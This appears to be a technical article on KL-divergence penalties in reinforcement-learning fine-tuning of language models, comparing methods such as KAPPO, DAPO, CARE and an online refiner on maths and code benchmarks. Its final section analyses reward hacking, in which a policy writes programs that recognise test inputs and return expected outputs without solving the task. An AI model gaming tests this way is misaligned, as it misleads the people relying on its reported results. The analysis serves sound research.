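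MARA rewards good outputs for being rare, whereas the chi-squared penalty heavily penalises the policy for making rare outputs common. MARA's bonus makes sense if a program can confirm that a rare answer is correct, but if a learned estimator supplies the score, the bonus is largest where the estimator probably had the fewest training examples.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes mode collapse, and that a KL penalty can only counteract this effect. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference.

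### Variety across problems

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) study a related effect in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. After reinforcement learning, a model often solves more problems on its first attempt but fewer when given many attempts. They call this sharpening because the model concentrates on solutions it could already find easily.

One remedy is to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Matrenok and colleagues derive the exact optimum of pass@k minus the KL penalty. For each prompt, it is a tilted distribution with the ordinary correct-or-incorrect reward, but with β replaced by

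β_eff = β / ( k (1 − s)^(k−1) ),

where s is the optimal policy's own probability of a correct answer. This s is the solution of

k (1 − s)^(k−1) = β log( s(1 − s_ref) / ( s_ref(1 − s) ) ),

where s_ref is the reference's success rate. If s is close to 1, further attempts add little, so β_eff is large and the policy stays near the reference. If success is rare, β_eff is smaller and the policy moves further.

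The table shows solutions for β = 0.5.

| Problem | Reference's success rate | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for pass@4 | β_eff for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 17.9 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

When the user has four attempts, training for four attempts barely changes the success rate on the easy problem and improves it more on the hard one. But it makes the success rate on the easy problem much lower when the user has only one attempt.

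Training for pass@k still gives every correct answer to a prompt the same reward, so correct answers keep the relative proportions they had in the reference model. It shifts effort between problems but, unlike MARA, doesn't make a rare correct method more common relative to a familiar one.

The formula also reduces the computation needed for training. Methods that directly optimise pass@k need several answers per prompt to calculate the learning signal. Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate s_ref once from the reference model's samples, solve for s, and give each prompt its own β or reward scale, which any ordinary training method can then use. On maths and code, this approach, called KAPPO, matched a direct pass@k method while generating far fewer answers.

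### Correcting the reward instead of limiting the policy

MARA and KAPPO change the reward or the penalty to get a more varied optimum, but both assume that the reward measures quality correctly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats errors in the estimated reward as the main problem and proposes correcting the reward for them.

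The method assumes that the estimator's errors on all the answers to a prompt add up to at most δ in absolute value. For each set of rewards this allows, the policy's regret is the gap between its average reward and that of the best policy for those rewards. Training minimises the largest possible regret.

This worst case has a simple form. Suppose the whole error δ falls on one answer x, whose true reward is then r(x) + δ. The best policy would always produce x, while the current policy's average would rise by only δp(x). Choosing the most damaging x gives

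worst-case regret = δ + max over x of [ r(x) − δp(x) ] − E_p[r(x)].

The formula encourages the policy to keep choosing answers that score almost as well as the best one. If two answers score 1 and 0.8 and δ is 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. As δ shrinks to zero, the policy always chooses the highest-scoring answer, and as δ grows, it approaches a uniform choice among all answers.

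Standard robust optimisation maximises the lowest average reward the policy might have. The paper argues this is too pessimistic because it can ignore useful information in the estimator's ranking.

The algorithm can't list every answer in practice, so it uses groups of sampled answers, as GRPO does. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward to favour answers that score well but have a low probability. The objective has no KL penalty, but the measured KL divergence from the reference still sets δ, so the assumed error and the correction both grow as the policy drifts.

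This use of KL supplies the reference's probabilities, which the formula does not contain. In the four-output example, the estimator's total error is 6. With δ = 6, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret produces D 83% of the time and C 17%, for a mean genuine reward of −0.5. A KL penalty with β = 2 gives 0.86 because it discourages producing D, which is rare under the reference, and here that rarity is a good reason to doubt D's score. The regret method protects against all errors of a given size, but it uses no information about which score is likely to be wrong.

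The paper tested the algorithm with a separate gold reward model in place of human judgement. On held-out prompts, standard robust optimisation reached a peak average gold score of 0.79, PPO reached 1.20, GRPO 1.27 and the regret method 1.43. This supports correcting for regret over correcting for the lowest possible reward. But these are peak scores, so the comparison assumes that training stops at the best point for each method.

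## Is the penalty needed when the reward can be checked by a program?

For some tasks, engineers can avoid the estimator's errors by replacing it with a program. The program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs code against unit tests, and the result serves as the reward, called a verifiable reward. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe for maths reasoning, a final answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known one and −1 otherwise. The team rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, because the checker might misread a more complicated expression. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the rewritten problem was a + b + c.

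A verifiable reward weakens the original case for the penalty. A learned reward model is reliable only near its training data, so the policy has to stay near that data too, whereas a program that checks answers works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar solutions. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) tested both kinds of reward by running PPO without a KL penalty on an arithmetic puzzle. The policy kept improving with the true reward, but with a learned reward model it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below the baseline, as it began to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Adding a KL penalty didn't solve this problem, because a strong penalty held back learning and a weak one let performance drop.

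However, the penalty also preserves variety and keeps behaviour that the task needs but the reward doesn't measure. A maths checker doesn't test whether the model still remembers facts or recognises what it doesn't know. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that without the penalty (β = 0), the objective doesn't refer to the original model, so nothing in it discourages forgetting.

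### Why developers removed the penalty

*DAPO* argues that RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, whereas training a model to reason at length can move it far away, so the KL penalty is unnecessary. This shows that the penalty would hinder such training, but it doesn't rule out that the penalty is also useful.

Much of the penalty comes from the length of the responses. Suppose a new style of reasoning raises the KL divergence by an average of 0.01 nats per token, or 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.04, a common setting, the penalty is 4 points, while correcting a wrong answer gains only 1 point if rewards are 0 and 1.

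In theory, the policy could be accurate without moving so far. If the reference solves a problem with probability s, a policy that produces only the reference's correct answers, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log(1/s). For a problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts, this is 6.9 nats, a penalty of only 0.28 points at β = 0.04. But a network can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones so precisely. Training is more likely to change general behaviour, such as how often the model checks its work, which affects many tokens in every response.

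The other common reason for dropping the penalty is to save memory and compute. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, notes that many recipes drop the KL term for efficiency. The penalty requires a frozen copy of the model, which has to process every response. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that copy takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter.

*DAPO* doesn't show how much removing the penalty helped. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024 and the full recipe reached 50%, but the step-by-step comparison between them includes only the other changes. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came with a rule that skips prompts on which all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong.

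Another of those changes, raising the upper clipping range from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, took over part of the penalty's role in preserving variety. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. The wider range gave rare tokens more room to rise and slowed the loss of entropy, but the ARMOR experiments found that DAPO training could still peak and then deteriorate in long runs.

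### What developers reported in 2026

*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large language model for coding and agent tasks, removes the KL term from the model's reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". That stage covered maths, science, code and tool use. Its rewards were all-or-nothing, but some came from judge models rather than programs. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a method for agents that work through the command line, also sets the KL term to zero.

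Other developers have kept the penalty. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes a small model that reads text in images. Its training uses the same variant of GRPO as GLM-5 but subtracts a KL term at every token. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Cursor's Composer 2 as examples of training with a KL penalty, and MiniMax-M1 and Magistral as examples of training on the reward alone.

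GLM-5's developers also brought a KL divergence back at the end of training. They found that optimising for one goal after another could gradually erode earlier skills. In the final stage, they used the last checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers, and the policy answered prompts from each teacher's training set. They replaced the usual advantage of each token with

log( p_teacher(token) / p(token) ).

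This has the same effect, token by token, as putting k1 in the reward with the teacher as the reference. The final stage therefore trains the policy to reduce its reverse KL from earlier versions of the model, with no task reward. The developers did not restrict how far the model moved while it was learning to reason, then trained it towards whichever checkpoint had the skill they wanted to recover.

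### Staying close to the model that produced the samples

Without a reference policy, training still has to limit the distance between the policy being updated and the policy that generated the samples. Clipping does part of this. The two policies can also differ because engineers usually generate text with one program and calculate gradients with another. These programs can give the same token different probabilities, even when they run the same model.

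*Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that this gap grew rapidly when its team trained Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model, with ordinary GRPO. The gradients grew too, and training became unstable. The team's solution, IcePop, ignores any token for which the two probabilities differ too much. GLM-5's version keeps a token only if the training program's probability is between half and twice the sampling program's.

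A mismatch between the two programs disrupted GLM-5's training. For each new token, the model attends only to the 2,048 earlier tokens it selects as most relevant. When the selection software was non-deterministic, the two programs could select different tokens, and after a few training steps performance dropped drastically and entropy fell sharply. Deterministic software solved the problem.

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, used a different filter, DPPO, to train command-line agents with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It approximates the total variation distance by treating the vocabulary as two options, the sampled token and everything else. The distance is then the difference between the token's two probabilities. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters:

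| Sampling probability | Training probability | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

GLM-5's rule discards the token in the first row and keeps the one in the second. A limit of 0.1 on the difference would do the reverse. It would allow large relative changes in rare tokens, which hardly alter the distribution, and exclude moderate changes in common ones, which alter it a lot.

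A KL penalty can also limit this kind of drift. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so there was no pretrained reference. GRPO was instead penalised, with β = 0.04, for diverging from the policy that had generated the batch. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks where rewards were rare and came only at the end, and its error rose during training. The paper attributes the benefit to keeping the policy near its own samples during several updates on them.

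Like PPO's clipping, none of these limits bounds the total drift. But training on the policy's own samples tends somewhat to keep the policy near its starting point. In an idealised version of training, each step multiplies the probability of every output by exp(ηr(x)) and rescales. As with repeated resets of the reference, n steps give the tilted distribution for β = 1/(nη), so training without a penalty passes through the same policies that a gradually weakening penalty would give. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the policy approaches one that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference. Of all policies that are always correct, this limiting policy has the smallest reverse KL from the reference.

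Supervised training on other people's solutions does not tend to keep the model close to where it started, because those solutions may be very unlike anything the model would write. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses on-policy reinforcement learning's preference for solutions near the starting model to explain why it forgets less. In real training, unlike the idealised version, all prompts share the same network parameters, so an update that improves the answer to a maths problem can also change the answer to an unrelated question.

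### Better at maths, worse at facts

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on new MATH problems and on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly. To measure calibration, they sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

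The table shows the results for GRPO. A MATH problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training | MATH, 3B | TruthfulQA, 3B | Calibration error, 3B | MATH, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | Calibration error, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| KL penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
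| CARE penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

Without a penalty, the models improved most at maths but lost about 14 to 15 points on TruthfulQA. The KL penalty prevented nearly all of that loss but roughly halved the improvement in maths. The pattern was the same with DAPO and GSPO, both variants of GRPO. The maths reward was a check against known answers, so the loss happened because the reward didn't cover factual questions, not because of a faulty reward estimator.

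To find out where the damage came from, Li and colleagues trained the 3B model without a penalty, using either only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. The TruthfulQA score fell to 37.9% with correct answers and to 31.0% with wrong ones. Training on only wrong answers also lowered the maths score to 29%. Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage, so one mistake in the last line lowers the probability of all the sound reasoning before it.

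The CARE penalty changes what the policy is compared with. An ordinary KL penalty averages log(p/p_ref), whereas CARE averages

log( p / ( αp + (1 − α)p_ref ) ),

with α = 0.8. The denominator is never less than αp, so the penalty on a token can't exceed log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the ordinary log-ratio is 6.8 and CARE's is 0.22. The policy can therefore adopt new steps cheaply. When it nearly abandons a token that the reference favours, the pull back towards the reference still grows without limit.

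A cap like this makes more sense for a verifiable reward than for a learned one. With a learned reward, it would also reduce the penalty on rare answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The experiment does not show whether a new kind of penalty is necessary. Li and colleagues varied α but kept β at 0.04 for both penalties. CARE is the weaker penalty at the same β, so an ordinary KL penalty with a smaller β might have achieved a similar balance.

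### Using the reference to correct mistakes

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, propose a constraint that acts only when a response needs correction. For programming tasks, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a program, and unit tests score it.
2. The reference model receives the problem, the program and its score. Its instructions are to copy a correct program exactly and to make minimal changes to a faulty one.
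3. The tests score the revised program. If it doesn't score higher than the original, training ignores it.
4. Otherwise, the policy also learns to imitate the revised program, alongside the usual reinforcement learning.

The policy no longer incurs a penalty for differing from the reference. As the policy improves, fewer of its programs need correcting, and the constraint weakens without any change to β.

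The team first compared three versions of PPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: one with the refiner, one with a KL penalty and one with neither. On dialogue, the reward came from a learned model, and on programming problems it came from compiling the code and running tests. In both cases, the reward kept rising with the refiner, levelled off with the KL penalty, and rose and then collapsed with neither. A program-checked reward therefore did not by itself make training stable.

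However, the settings made instability more likely. Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training began to collapse even with a default KL penalty, then tuned the penalty to restore stability. The result shows that a KL penalty can stabilise training at a high learning rate, but not that training at a lower rate needs one.

They then compared the refiner with DAPO, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Averaged over four Python benchmarks, the original model solved 25.2% of problems, DAPO raised this to 29.3% and the refiner raised it to 33.0%. The reported gain of 30.8% is relative to the original model, and the relative gain over DAPO is about 13%. Training with the refiner took 26.3 hours, 48% longer than the 17.8 hours for DAPO.

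The refiner is given the score and a second try at each problem, so it supplies successful programs that the policy hadn't found. Part of the gain may come from these programs rather than from restraint. Adding correct answers from the reference may have helped ARMOR in the same way. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 for its DAPO run, although DAPO normally has no KL term. A fairer test would give DAPO the same number of extra attempts.

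### Does training add new skills or sharpen old ones?

How much a penalty hinders training depends partly on what training has to change. If reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it already favours, the best policy may be close to the reference. If the model has to learn new ways of solving problems, even a moderate penalty could make them harder to learn.

Mittal and colleagues compared the two directly. Some runs rewarded correct answers, while others used the response's log-probability under the original model as the reward. The second reward favours responses the model was already likely to write, whether or not they are correct. They also tried beam search, which looks for a high-probability response without any training.

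The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the end of training, either in one attempt or in at least one of 16 attempts. The AIME results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The results on Math-500, an easier test, are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Method | AIME 2024, 1 attempt | AIME 2024, 16 attempts | Math-500, 1 attempt | Math-500, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 | 45.6 | 58.3 | 87.5 |
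| Beam search | 30.0 | not reported | 69.2 | not reported |
| Trained to sharpen | 12.0 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 26.3 |
| Correctness reward, no penalty | 40.9 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 87.9 |
| Correctness reward, β = 0.0001 | 45.3 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 88.2 |
| Correctness reward, β = 0.01 | 36.9 | 56.7 | 64.0 | 88.7 |

On Math-500, the results look like sharpening. The correctness reward raised the score for one attempt by 8.6 points but barely changed the score for 16 attempts, and beam search did even better without any training. On AIME, beam search hardly helped, while the correctness reward raised both scores substantially.

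Training to sharpen eventually collapsed because it favoured short responses. Every token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one. A 20-token reply with an average token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.12, while a 500-token solution with an average of 0.99 has a total below 0.01. When the team calculated probabilities over a fixed length, so that stopping early no longer helped, the final Math-500 score was 60.0% instead of 19.6%.

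Mittal and colleagues conclude that the correctness reward adds something that sharpening can't. The final scores support this, but the best checkpoints were closer. Before it collapsed, the sharpened model solved 35.4% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 60.0% in 16. The final model trained on correctness solved 66.7% in 16, a difference of two problems out of the competition's 30. Sharpening alone may account for much of the improvement, although the correctness reward made that improvement far more reliable.

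A penalty of β = 0.0001 didn't lower accuracy, but β = 0.01 did on AIME. On that benchmark, the smaller penalty beat no penalty by only about one problem, which is too little to show that it helped. At β = 0.0001, 100 nats of divergence lowers the penalised reward by only 0.01 points, so it is uncertain whether the penalty would protect the factual knowledge that Li and colleagues measured.

### When the checking program is wrong

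A program that checks answers can also reward bad ones. Ivison and colleagues generated thousands of command-line tasks, each with its own tests, and used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review them. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer in files the agent could read. They used the same model to repair the faulty tasks before training on them. These percentages are one model's estimates, but they suggest that automatically written tests need checking.

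Suppose the reference model solves a programming task properly 20% of the time, and 1% of the time writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the task. Suppose also that both kinds of program always pass the tests, so they get the same reward. Without a penalty, a policy that always cheats scores as well as one that always solves the task, but with a penalty of any strength, the optimal policy keeps proper solutions 20 times as common as cheating.

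Now suppose that proper solutions sometimes run out of time, so only 90% of them pass, while the cheating program always does. Without a penalty, the best policy always cheats. With a penalty, the ratio of cheating to proper solutions is

(0.01/0.20) × exp(0.1/β).

Cheating makes up 12% of the combined probability of cheating and solving the task at β = 0.1, 88% at β = 0.02, and practically all of it at β = 0.001. The tiny penalties that leave reasoning unharmed therefore do almost nothing to prevent cheating once it earns a higher reward than solving the task.

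Random mistakes by the checker do less harm. If it passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, right answers still earn more on average, so training still favours them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training with such errors, including the effect of a penalty on changes in the overall share of wrong answers. The penalty contributes −β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) to the rate of change of ℓ, the log-odds of a wrong answer, which pulls ℓ back towards its value under the reference, ℓ_ref. This limits the damage when the checker rewards wrong answers, but it also preserves some of the reference's mistakes when the checker is accurate.

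Some rewards reliably identify right actions but not wrong ones. *GUI-Libra* rewards an agent for choosing the same action as a human demonstration, such as clicking a particular button, but a different action may complete the task equally well. The paper therefore keeps the KL penalty, and uses Pinsker's inequality to show how the penalty limits the agent's drift from the reference. If the divergence is at most 0.02 nats in every situation, the probability of any action differs from the reference's by at most 0.1. These differences can still add up over a long task, as they did in the insulin simulation.
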